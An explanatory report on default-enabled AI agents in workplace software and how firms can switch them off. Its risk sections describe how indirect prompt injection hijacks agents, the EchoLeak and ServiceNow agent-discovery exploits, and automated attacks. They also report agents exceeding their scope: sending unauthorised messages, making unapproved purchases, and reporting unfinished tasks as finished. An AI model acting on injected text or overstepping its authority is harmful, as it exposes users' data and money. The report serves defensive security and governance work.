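# Whether organisations can opt out of default-enabled AI agent features in software

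## What default-enabled agents are and what opting out can mean

An AI agent is software in which an AI model takes actions, such as clicking, sending or editing, rather than only answering questions. Software vendors now add agents to browsers, programming tools and office applications that organisations already pay for. Many of these agents are default-enabled, which means staff can use them unless someone in the organisation changes a setting. An organisation that does not want such an agent has to opt out. An opt-in agent stays off until someone turns it on.

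The workplace messaging service Slack, owned by Salesforce, is an ordinary example. For years its Slackbot was a minor helper that delivered notifications and carried out simple commands. Martin reported in *New Slackbot Is Now Generally Available* that Salesforce announced a new Slackbot on 13 January 2026, to reach customers on the higher paid plans over the following weeks. The new Slackbot is an agent that, according to Slack, searches a company's messages and files, creates presentations, automates tasks and takes actions in Salesforce's customer database. Firms on the Business+ plan had it by 26 January. Enterprise customers could enable or restrict it before 9 February. For those that did neither, Slack scheduled the rollout for 10 to 23 February, giving every member access unless the firm had turned off all AI features. An enterprise customer could therefore get the agent without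 anyone there choosing it, because an administrator missed the January announcement.

### Who decides, and when

Organisations usually opt out through an admin policy, a setting that an administrator applies to users and that those users may be unable to change. On Slack's plans for large companies, administrators can allow everyone, no one, or selected people and groups to use Slackbot. If nobody has configured a policy, the vendor's default applies.

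A feature that no administrator has configured may be off or on. GitHub (2025) treated an unconfigured company-wide policy for Copilot, its AI assistant for programmers, as disabled for the organisations within that company. But under GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), most AI models that no administrator has configured are on by default. For customers in Europe and Japan, Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization* describes settings that start off, with a pop-up that asks each user to choose if the administrator has not.

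The vendor, an administrator, a team or a single user can decide whether an agent is on. Teams decide when an administrator delegates the choice to them. For example, a company's Copilot administrator can mark a model "optional" and leave the choice to whoever runs each division's account. A user's refusal normally covers only that user, so an organisation that wants an agent off needs a policy and cannot rely on asking staff not to use it.

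Vendors often release a feature as a preview, or trial, before moving it to general availability, the full release, and the default setting often changes between the two stages. When a feature connecting Google's Gemini assistant to Gmail, Calendar and Drive was about to leave its trial stage, Google (2025) told administrators that its setting would turn on by default. A firm that checked only during the preview and found the feature off could miss this change.

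Even an explicit opt-out can stop applying if the vendor changes which setting controls a feature. In July 2026, Microsoft removed the agents built into Teams, its chat and meeting application, from the control of the company-wide switch for Microsoft apps (Microsoft, 2026). Settings that administrators had made for individual agents stayed in place. But if a firm had turned off the company-wide switch and had not configured the agents individually, their availability changed to allowed. Microsoft told customers that they did not need to act before the rollout, but recommended that they review this setting.

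### Five degrees of opting out

Administrators, vendors and journalists all use "off" for quite different states. The scale below separates them by what stops and what can carry on.

| Degree | What changes | What can still run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden | The button or panel disappears from the screen | The agent itself, through another menu or application, and any processing in the background |
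| 2. Blocked for users | Users cannot start the agent | Other agents in the same product, and access to the same data from a neighbouring application |
| 3. Cut off from data | The agent cannot touch the organisation's data, whoever starts it | The agent itself, for work that needs none of that data, such as a web search |
| 4. Removed | The component is gone from the device or account | Processing on the vendor's own servers; a later update may also bring the component back |
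| 5. Processing stopped | The vendor stops the data processing connected with the agent | Nothing new, though the vendor may still hold data it collected earlier |

The degrees run roughly from weak to strong, but a stronger one does not always include the weaker ones. A firm can block an agent's access to the firm's files but leave the agent's button in place. It can also delete a component from every laptop while the vendor continues to analyse records on the vendor's own servers.

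Vendors' switches often fall between two degrees, though Slack's "No one" option is clearly degree 2. Google's switches are harder to place. Gemini features are on by default in its Workspace office suite, and an administrator can turn them off in Drive, the file store. But a user in Gmail can still ask Gemini about a Drive file, so the switch stops people from using Gemini in Drive without keeping Gemini out of the files stored there. One switch also may not cover every agent in a product. Under Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), two agents stayed available to everyone with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, even where an administrator had disabled Copilot agents.

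The wording of a setting needs the most careful reading at degree 3. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes separate switches for Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive as sources for Gemini. Turning a source off stops Gemini from searching it unprompted, but Gemini still reads a file from that source if a user names it. This restriction is useful but falls short of degree 3. Slack comes closer for selected material, since administrators on Enterprise plans can restrict Slackbot's access to given channels, shared documents and lists. Delays also complicate opting out. TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* noted that Google's feature went live within one to three days of its announcement, whereas switching off a source can need up to 48 hours to take full effect.

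Removal (degree 4) makes most sense for software on a firm's own machines. Customers of an online service often have nothing to uninstall. Microsoft, for example, describes the built-in Teams agents as part of the core product, with no separate installation.

Degree 5 is the hardest to see from outside. TechTarget pointed out that hiding an assistant or blocking access to it does not necessarily stop the system behind it from processing or retaining information. In the same article, Justin Henkel, head of information security at the software company SolarWinds, advised customers to verify that data no longer goes to the model or to a third party, and that leftover logging has ended. Related processing can also have its own switches, which an administrator who accepts the agent but not that processing has to find separately. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Use Case Classification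 On by Default* described a November 2026 feature that sorts agent sessions into types of use and is on by default for customers in a Microsoft preview programme.

None of the five degrees covers guardrails, which limit what a running agent may do. One such guardrail is the Confirm button that Slackbot shows before it edits a shared document.

### How much a default changes what people choose

A vendor could answer all this by saying that anyone who objects can turn the agent off. The strength of that answer depends on how often people change a default setting, which psychologists and economists have studied for decades.

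*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies. The researchers searched up to May 2017 for studies that offered the same choice in opt-out and opt-in forms, and found 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. More than half of the participants came from one trial on German households' electricity. Across the datasets, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

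Results varied a great deal around the average. Forty-six datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed the reverse. Jachimowicz and colleagues examined three possible mechanisms. People may take a default as advice (endorsement), may find it less effort to leave alone (ease), or may come to regard it as what they already have (endowment). Defaults had larger effects in studies whose design suggested endorsement or endowment. Ease made no measurable difference, though the researchers warned that few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Two trained coders also judged the mechanisms from each study's design, so these findings are tentative. They do fit the software case rather well. Google recommends that administrators keep every data source on, which is endorsement, and removing an agent that staff have used for three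 months means taking away something they already have, which is endowment.

None of the studies listed in the meta-analysis concerns IT administrators. The closest ones involve other professionals, and one of them suggests caution in assuming that default effects carry over to administrators. *Does experience eliminate the effect of a default option?* (Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues, 2009) randomly varied the pre-set answer when environmental economists registered for a conference and had to say whether they would offset their carbon emissions. The default had no significant effect. These people knew the subject and could change the answer with almost no effort. An administrator who already has a firm view on agents and knows where to find the setting may behave the same way.

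Two other bodies of evidence come closer to the organisations in question. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, by Xu, Jin and colleagues, examined the configurations of all customers running one version of a commercial storage system. There were many thousands of them, mostly enterprises with professional administrators. Of the system's 412 settings, 223 had each been changed by fewer than 1% of customers, and only 25 had each been changed by a majority. A setting that everyone leaves alone may simply have a good default, so these counts alone prove little. The support records are stronger evidence, because 94 of the 207 configuration errors for which the researchers knew the settings arose when a customer wrongly kept a default. However, administrators changed settings with a visible effect, such as turning a function on, much more often than obscure technical ones. A switch for an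 agent has a visible effect, provided that the administrator knows the switch exists.

The second body of evidence concerns firms as buyers. The University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* summarises a study of two Swiss electricity suppliers that moved customers to a slightly more expensive renewable tariff unless they objected. At one supplier, the share of small and medium-sized firms on conventional power fell from 97% to 23%, and 71% of such firms were still on the green tariff in the sixth year. Households stayed with the default a little more often, at 80%. The study compared customers before and after the change, without random assignment, and an electricity tariff carries no security risk. Still, the size of the shift strongly suggests that defaults influence businesses too.

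The evidence makes it likely that an opt-out release leaves agents running at many firms that would never have switched them on. Nobody outside the vendors can say how many. The direct measure would be the share of customers who change the setting, but neither GitHub nor Slack gave that figure when announcing its rollout.

### The argument over opt-out releases

Vendors say they switch features on by default so that customers get improvements without waiting. GitHub says in *About default availability of Copilot models* that users benefit by receiving the latest models without an administrator stepping in. Slack (2026) promised "nothing to install, nothing to learn, and nothing new to manage".

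Research on defaults supports the argument for enabling features by default more than critics tend to acknowledge. If administrators leave most settings alone, some firms will miss opt-in features they would have liked because nobody looked for them. Automatic enrolment in retirement savings relies on the same tendency to leave defaults alone. In one study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was the default.

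Critics reply that administrators still have to find out where the data goes, which outside company supplies the model and whether the firm's own rules permit it, but now they must do so after the feature is on and to the vendor's timetable. Henkel told TechTarget that a new AI capability can "quietly create exposure" inside a product the customer has already vetted. Aelin Golsarry, a technology adviser, argued in the same article that enterprise AI should be opt-in, and that the question of who had the authority to turn it on comes before how to turn it off. Companies seem to have little spare capacity for such reviews. In an Ernst & Young poll of 500 US executives in February 2026, 78% said that AI adoption was outpacing their company's ability to manage it.

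Critics also charge that vendors enable features by default to raise adoption figures and help justify prices. No vendor gives this as its reason, so the evidence is circumstantial. Google raised Workspace prices in early 2025 while including Gemini by default, and 9to5Google reported that some administrators could find no way to turn the features off. Slack gave Business+ customers an introductory period without message limits on the new Slackbot and set 1 April 2026 as the date it would start enforcing them. Letting customers form a habit before limits apply is a familiar sales method, though the product may still be useful to them.

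Asking what the vendor is switching on resolves much of the disagreement. A newer model behind a feature that the firm has already reviewed changes little. GitHub gave four weeks' notice of its model default, preserved every explicit choice and excluded models outside its data retention agreement, and opt-out seems defensible on those terms. The case for opt-out is weaker for whole features, to which GitHub applied a similar default in October 2026, according to Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*. It is weakest for something like Slackbot. A firm that once approved a messaging service has never considered whether software should act across its messages, files and customer records. Nor has it considered what happens if that software encounters a prompt injection, which is text planted in a page, email or file that an AI model obeys as if its user had written it. For such a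 release, the critics have the better case, and opt-in is the more reasonable default.

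## What risk an agent adds when it is switched on

Whether opting out is worth the trouble depends on what the agent could do if left on. Security researchers discuss the danger of prompt injection most, but even without an attacker, agents make mistakes, access data they do not need and send it to outside servers.

### How an attacker turns an agent against its user

Suppose an employee asks an agent to go through their email, and one message comes from an attacker. A successful attack takes four steps.

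1. The attacker puts instructions for an AI model into the message, perhaps in a form that a human reader cannot see.
2. The agent's software combines the employee's request, the vendor's standing instructions and the text of the emails, and passes everything to the AI model.
3. The model treats the attacker's text as part of the job. Many of these applications have no reliable way to keep instructions and data apart, as Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, explain.
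4. The agent carries out the attacker's instructions with the employee's logins and permissions, for example by forwarding a file.

Researchers call this indirect injection because the attacker never messages the agent. In a direct injection, someone types the hostile text into the chat.

An agent in a web browser also weakens the protection that normally stops one website from reading or acting on another. According to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026), the agent receives a third-party advertisement and the site's own checkout button as the same kind of text. If the model acts on the advertisement's text, the agent can press the button with the user's authority.

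Stealing data in this way requires an agent that has access to private data, reads content that outsiders can write, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops the theft. Sabotage doesn't require all three, since an agent that can delete records or make payments can do damage without reading anything private. Agents in office software are especially exposed because a mailbox alone supplies both private data and messages from strangers.

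### Two products whose defaults were the weakness

In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office suite, and named it EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee did not have to click on anything. If Copilot drew on that email while working for the employee, the attacker's text could make it leak private data from the session. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the data could leave through an automatically loaded image, using a Microsoft web address that Copilot's protections allowed. The attack also got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.

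Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to act, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported. The flaw has a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* traced the exposure to the settings that Copilot shipped with. The attack needed Copilot only to display an answer, so a firm that had switched off only its ability to take actions, such as editing or sending, could still have leaked data.

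ServiceNow sells software that companies use to track IT requests and other internal work. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested ServiceNow's AI agents, called Now Assist, and published the results in November 2025. Three defaults together let one agent find another and give it work: the available AI models supported this "agent discovery", agents in the same channel joined the same team, and every newly published agent was visible to the other agents on its team.

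Costello ran all the tests with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. In one, Costello created a junior user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and planted a prompt injection in one of that user's tickets. When an administrator asked a harmless agent to process the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the junior user's ticket. This worked because the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task. In further tests, the agents gave a malicious user administrator rights and emailed records out of the company.

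ServiceNow confirmed that its product was behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, so it has an interest in publicising it, but ServiceNow did not dispute Costello's findings. The attacks succeed only if an agent's tools run without supervision, though, and the ServiceNow setting that would force all of them to run that way is off by default.

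Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for all customers, but at organisations using ServiceNow, an administrator had to learn about agent discovery and then separate the agents or require supervision. AppOmni found that most users, and even administrators, do not know that the components behind agent discovery exist.

### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that agents working without supervision will not be able to recognise every injection, even with better models. If they are right, an organisation that leaves such an agent on cannot count on better models to remove the risk.

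Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Nothing in the email looks like an attack, and the right response depends only on whether the approval is real. An agent that cannot check this receives the same text in both cases, so it must treat them the same way. If it pays a fraudster with probability p, it refuses an honest colleague with probability 1 − p. Making the agent more suspicious therefore reduces fraud only by blocking more genuine requests. They base this argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of its setting.

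In an experiment with an AI email assistant, two detection programs from Meta were tested on separating emails that falsely claimed authority from otherwise identical emails that did not. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Safety training could make the problem worse. When the user had asked only for a summary, a model trained to resist prompt injection sent an unauthorised reply to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the model it was based on.

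Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an automated attacker that revised its emails after each failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by Anthropic, powered both the attacker and the assistant, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. Ordinary emails claiming authority succeeded 0.67% of the time. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of cases, with up to 15 attempts in each of three parallel runs, and its first email worked in 61.4%. The researchers then tried the attacker's best emails, unchanged, on assistants running other companies' models. The emails succeeded 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

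The "always" in the title is stronger than the argument supports. The proof applies only if a true claim and a false one look identical to the agent, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it does not establish how often this happens. A firm can make the two distinguishable by verifying who sent a message, looking up the approval in its own records or asking the user. Human employees face the same problem with fraudulent invoices, and many firms require a second check before paying. The attack rates also come from tests that favoured the attacker, who knew the assistant's instructions and received feedback after every attempt, and vendors have since released newer models. So the argument is a good reason not to wait for a perfect model, but it does not predict how often a given company's agent will fail.

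Iqbal's experimental system limits the damage from an attack even when the model is fooled. It gives the model one element of a web page at a time and keeps it from using one element's text to decide what to do with another. On 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks, 73.1% of attacks got through a conventional design and 12.8% got through Iqbal's. The attacks that got through Iqbal's design could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The design disrupted 3.7% of tasks. It does not cover a site whose owner is the attacker, and it relies on users to refuse bad requests.

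Vendors do not promise to eliminate prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone. OpenAI, as Iqbal quotes it, considers injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### What the vendors' latest defences achieve

The vendors' own tests, however, show rapid improvement. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder, and those for OpenAI's model come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

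| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
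| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios in a web browser | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

Opus 5's score in the browser is excellent, though 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true attack success rate of about 2%. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment, but in another, attacks usually succeeded once the attacker had enough attempts. A vendor that quotes a single percentage should therefore also state the environment and how many attempts the attacker had.

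GPT-6 Sol's two scores also differ greatly. The worse one matters more here because hostile text reaches agents mostly through web pages, emails and files. The previous generation had the same weakness, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Outside testers are less reassuring. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor says no other known test has breached that model. The company sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in reporting weaknesses, as model makers do in reporting that their models are safe.

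These figures don't measure the risk of the product a company buys. An office application may use an older model, connect it to more data or leave out some of the safeguards in the test. The figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews Anthropic's newest safety report, which has a section on prompt injection. An administrator should ask which model an agent currently runs on and look up that model's report.

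### Risks that need no attacker

Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is trying to trick them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that scope. Three leading models carried out the improper request in 29.9% to 36.2% of cases when they had seen no earlier exchanges, and in 7.0% to 24.5% after they had seen some legitimate requests.

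In another test, a colleague's email combined a permitted internal task with an outside message that nobody had authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user said plainly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for Claude and GPT-5.4, and to 12% for GPT-5.2. Clear instructions help a great deal, but staff often give brief, casual ones when they delegate.

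Agents can also have more access than their users realise. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking a coding agent to find the cause of a stray scroll bar and then leaving the room. A few minutes later, the agent was opening windows in Willison's everyday browser, which Willison had neither requested nor thought possible. No harm followed. In a company, an agent with an employee's permissions can reach every file the employee can open, including files that were shared too widely years ago and forgotten. The agent may then include the contents of such a file in a summary or an email while carrying out an ordinary request.

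Data can also leave the company when the agent works as designed. An agent that reads a page or document passes its contents to an AI model, which often runs on another company's servers. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. The recipient may not be the company that sold the software, because nearly all of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. For a firm bound by confidentiality agreements, this alone may be reason to opt out, even if the agent resists attacks well.

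### What vendors disclose about their agents

The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, records what developers tell the public about 30 widely used agents, with 45 pieces of information about each, as of 31 December 2025. It grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5. Business agents often run at levels 3 to 5, but they can look less autonomous because a person first sets them up step by step at level 1 or 2. After that, an incoming email or a database change may start them with nobody involved.

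Developers publish much less about safety than about features. Of the 240 safety entries in the index, 135 are empty. Developers have published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a safety report on the agent itself. For the rest, a customer can at best read about the underlying model, although much of an agent's risk comes from the tools and permissions around that model. Business agents have the largest share of empty safety entries, at 66%. Four of the 30 agents have no documented way to stop them while they work.

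The researchers used public documents and did not test the products, so an empty entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing. They gave developers four weeks to correct the record, but only four developers made substantive comments. Some entries may have changed during 2026.

The index includes a case study of Comet, an agentic browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its AI can navigate pages and act on them with the user's logins. Once a user gives Comet a task, they have little opportunity to step in. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, no outside testing and no documented sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach). Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but no safety results for Comet itself. During 2025, security researchers found several ways to inject instructions into the browser, including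 one that extracted data from connected services. In a separate test that Iqbal cites, researchers sent Comet to a fake Walmart shop to buy a watch. In some runs it entered the saved card details and completed the purchase without asking. The research firm Gartner has advised companies to block such browsers for now.

### How common attacks are on the live web

Laboratory tests assume that an attack reaches the agent. To find out how often web pages contain one, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, spread over 285 sites. Site owners had placed about 80% of the injections themselves, and many wanted only to keep AI programs away from their content or to detect them. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed injections with unusual wording. In 5,200 trials,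 13 models complied with the injections in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

Google searched the same public archive and published its findings in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and messages meant to keep AI agents away. The few injections that tried to steal data were crude. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated. Its search left out most social media.

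Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave a more worrying account in March 2026, describing the technique as actively weaponised. In its records, 28.6% of injections were meant only to produce irrelevant output, but 14.2% were meant to destroy data. Others were meant to trigger purchases or payments, including one for $5,000. Unit 42 also found a page designed to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer, though it knew of no confirmed case of this working on a reviewer in actual use.

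Google and Unit 42 counted attempted attacks, and neither identified a company that had lost money or data. Their evidence therefore suggests that the threat on public web pages is real but still immature. It is weak evidence about the threat from email, where an attacker can pick a target and write to it directly.

### A worked example of exposure

A simple calculation shows how these rates combine. All the inputs are invented. A company has 400 users, each of whom gives a browser agent 5 tasks a day, and each task takes the agent through 20 pages. One page in 10,000 is hostile, and 1% of attacks succeed. Over 250 working days:

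- 400 × 5 × 20 × 250 = 10,000,000 pages visited
- 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 hostile pages
- 1,000 × 1% = 10 successful attacks

| Input | Invented value | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the agent | 400 | An opt-out, for everyone or for some groups |
| Tasks per user per day | 5 | Rules about what staff may use the agent for |
| Pages per task | 20 | A guardrail that limits how far the agent may browse |
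| Share of hostile pages | 1 in 10,000 | A guardrail that permits only approved sites |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 1% | A more resistant model, or a guardrail such as an approval prompt |

An opt-out for all staff reduces the number of users to zero, so the calculation gives zero successful attacks whatever the other inputs are. Leaving the agent on only for the 40 people who need it gives one successful attack a year, as does keeping it on for all 400 people with a guardrail that stops nine out of ten attacks. Doing both reduces this to one every ten years. Limiting the data that the agent can reach may not change the number of successful attacks, but it reduces the harm each one does.

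The 1% figure is in a realistic range. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports the same figure for attacks on Anthropic's browser extension and calls it a meaningful risk. In that kind of test, Anthropic gives its simulated attacker 100 attempts per environment, more than most web pages would get.

The assumed share of hostile pages is probably too high for the public web today. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues measured, the agents would encounter about 80 injections a year, many of them harmless, and 0.8 would succeed. Email could raise the total. If an attacker emailed all 400 users once and their agents read the messages, the same 1% success rate would give four successful injections.

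The calculation also assumes that the opt-out blocks the agent rather than just hiding its button. If staff respond to a block by using another agent that nobody has switched off, they give that agent their tasks and logins.

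## Agents in web browsers: configure, restrict or block

Google and Microsoft have each added AI to more than one part of their software, so an employee's laptop may have several AI features that work with web pages. Turning one off can leave another running. The table shows what staff get if no administrator has configured anything.

| Feature | Does it act on web pages? | Main policy | If nobody configures it |
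|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini assistant in Chrome | No, it answers questions and drafts text | GeminiSettings | On, in countries where Google offers it |
| Auto browse in Chrome | Yes | GeminiActOnWebSettings | Probably off for work accounts |
| Browsing with Copilot in Edge | Yes | AllowBrowsingWithCopilot | Off, but users can turn it on |
| In-app browsing in the Copilot desktop app | No, it opens links | BrowsingEnabled | Off until 3 January 2027, then on |

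Only auto browse and browsing with Copilot are agents. The other two still matter to administrators, because an assistant that only reads and answers can also leak data, as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed.

### Chrome's Gemini assistant

Gemini in Chrome is an assistant in a panel beside the page. It summarises articles, drafts emails and answers questions about what the user has open. It can read up to ten tabs at once, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), and can draw on the user's Gmail, Drive and Calendar if the user agrees.

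Google has switched the assistant on by default from the start. In September 2025, it told administrators in the US that staff would have the assistant unless the firm had already disabled the Gemini app (Google, 2025). Google's *Gemini in Chrome expands to more countries and languages* (2026) announced the same default for Canada, New Zealand, India and other countries, except at firms that had disabled either the Gemini app or Chrome's own Gemini setting. A Canadian firm that had disabled neither was therefore due to get the assistant in the rollout that began on 10 March, whatever its Workspace plan.

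The assistant works only if both of those settings are on, so disabling one is enough to block it. GeminiSettings affects only the browser, which makes it the better choice for a firm that wants to keep the Gemini app. *Gemini in Chrome*, Google's help page for administrators, lists the setting in the admin console under Devices > Chrome > Settings > Generative AI > Gemini integrations. An administrator can apply it to the whole firm, a department or a group. The change usually takes effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone.

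A broader policy, GenAiDefaultSettings, controls the default for Chrome's AI features as a group. If an administrator sets it to "Do not allow", GeminiSettings changes from allowed to not allowed unless it has been configured separately. Individual features that someone has explicitly allowed stay allowed, so an administrator should check for those too.

GenAiDefaultSettings is available only in Google's admin console. Many firms manage Chrome with another company's tool, and in their browsers Gemini stays allowed until someone sets GeminiSettings directly. By default, Google may also use data from these firms' use of Chrome's built-in AI features, such as the writing helper and the tab organiser, to improve its models. The default for browsers managed through Google's cloud service rules this out. Gemini in Chrome has separate terms, and Google says it does not train models on what Workspace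 customers enter there.

Turning off Gemini also leaves AI Mode available. This is a version of Google Search that answers questions in the address bar and on the new tab page. Users can share their open tabs with AI Mode and, since Chrome 146, files from Google Drive. Administrators control it with the AIModeSettings and SearchContentSharingSettings policies. If a firm disables only GeminiSettings, its users could still share the contents of web pages with Google's AI through AI Mode. The GenAiDefaultSettings policy covers both Gemini and AI Mode.

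### Customers and countries without the assistant

Google (2025) announced in October that it would block Gemini in Chrome for customers who had signed its HIPAA Business Associate Amendment. Organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, need such a contract before a supplier handles patient records for them. At launch, some of the Gemini app's compliance certifications did not cover Gemini in Chrome.

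A hospital that has signed the amendment should still set GeminiSettings to off, because Google can lift its block once it has the missing certifications, and the default setting would then allow the assistant. A company that holds health data but never signed the amendment gets no block.

The European Union is another exception. Google's supported regions included no EU country in May 2026, and the assistant was still not generally available there in late August. In the question thread *AI-powered workflows*, a Google community manager attributed the delay to EU law on data protection and digital markets (Rafa, 2026). Staff in the EU may therefore lack the assistant even though their firm's settings allow it. If Google launches it in the EU on the terms it used in Canada, every firm there that has not configured the policy will get it. Administrators can prevent this by disabling GeminiSettings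 now.

### Chrome's auto browse

Auto browse, Chrome's agent, works through web pages in the user's tabs to complete tasks such as booking travel or copying details from a document into a customer database. With the user's permission, it can sign in to sites with passwords stored in Google Password Manager.

Google first released auto browse to some consumers in Chrome 144. On 22 April 2026, Still and Berschadski (2026) announced in *New ways to navigate the AI era* that eligible Workspace users in the US could also use it, and that it "can now be turned on via policy". This wording implies that auto browse is opt-in for firms.

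Google's documentation has been inconsistent, however. In May, its help page for administrators still listed auto browse as unavailable to managed users, meaning people whose browser or account an organisation controls. By June, Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* included it among the assistant's features. The May page was probably out of date, but administrators should not rely on that guess. Setting GeminiActOnWebSettings to off disables auto browse whichever page is right. Disabling Gemini in Chrome should also stop auto browse, since it runs inside the assistant. Firms that want to allow the agent only on some sites can use the related policies GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs and GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs.

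Google has built limits into auto browse. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may hand a task back to the user to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It should also ask for confirmation before some other steps, such as sending an email. Auto browse does not perform administrative actions in Google's admin console, so an employee with administrator rights cannot use it to change the firm's settings there.

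According to the same help page, auto browse may mistakenly order something without permission, put the wrong quantity in a basket or report an unfinished task as finished. The first mistake means that the approval prompt can fail, so a firm should treat the prompt as one protection among several and keep its own limits on who can spend money.

UC Today's *Google Brings Agentic AI Browsing to Android* (2026) raises a further objection. Google asks for confirmation before "sensitive" tasks and gives purchases and social media posts as examples, but many consequential actions at work look nothing like these. Changing a supplier's bank details, for instance, only requires filling in and saving a form. The objection is sound because Google designed auto browse for consumers first and cannot know which ordinary forms matter most to a particular firm. An administrator can compensate by adding the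 systems that hold such forms to the blocked list.

According to Google's help page in August, another agent, Gemini Spark, can also use auto browse to complete tasks for users, such as shopping or making reservations. A firm that permits auto browse therefore needs to decide whether to permit Spark as well.

A policy that blocks Chrome's auto browse agent on work accounts may not cover an employee who switches to a personal account. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported on 4 December that Google was extending auto browse, previously limited to its Pro and Ultra plans, to a cheaper consumer plan in the US and India. More employees will now have the agent in their personal accounts, and some will sign in to those accounts on work laptops. Administrators can also apply Chrome's policies to enrolled browsers, which are copies of Chrome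 that the firm has registered with Google. A firm that wants auto browse off its laptops should apply the policy to both accounts and browsers. It should check phones too, because Google planned to bring auto browse to Chrome on Android from the end of June.

### Edge: "off by default" and "disabled"

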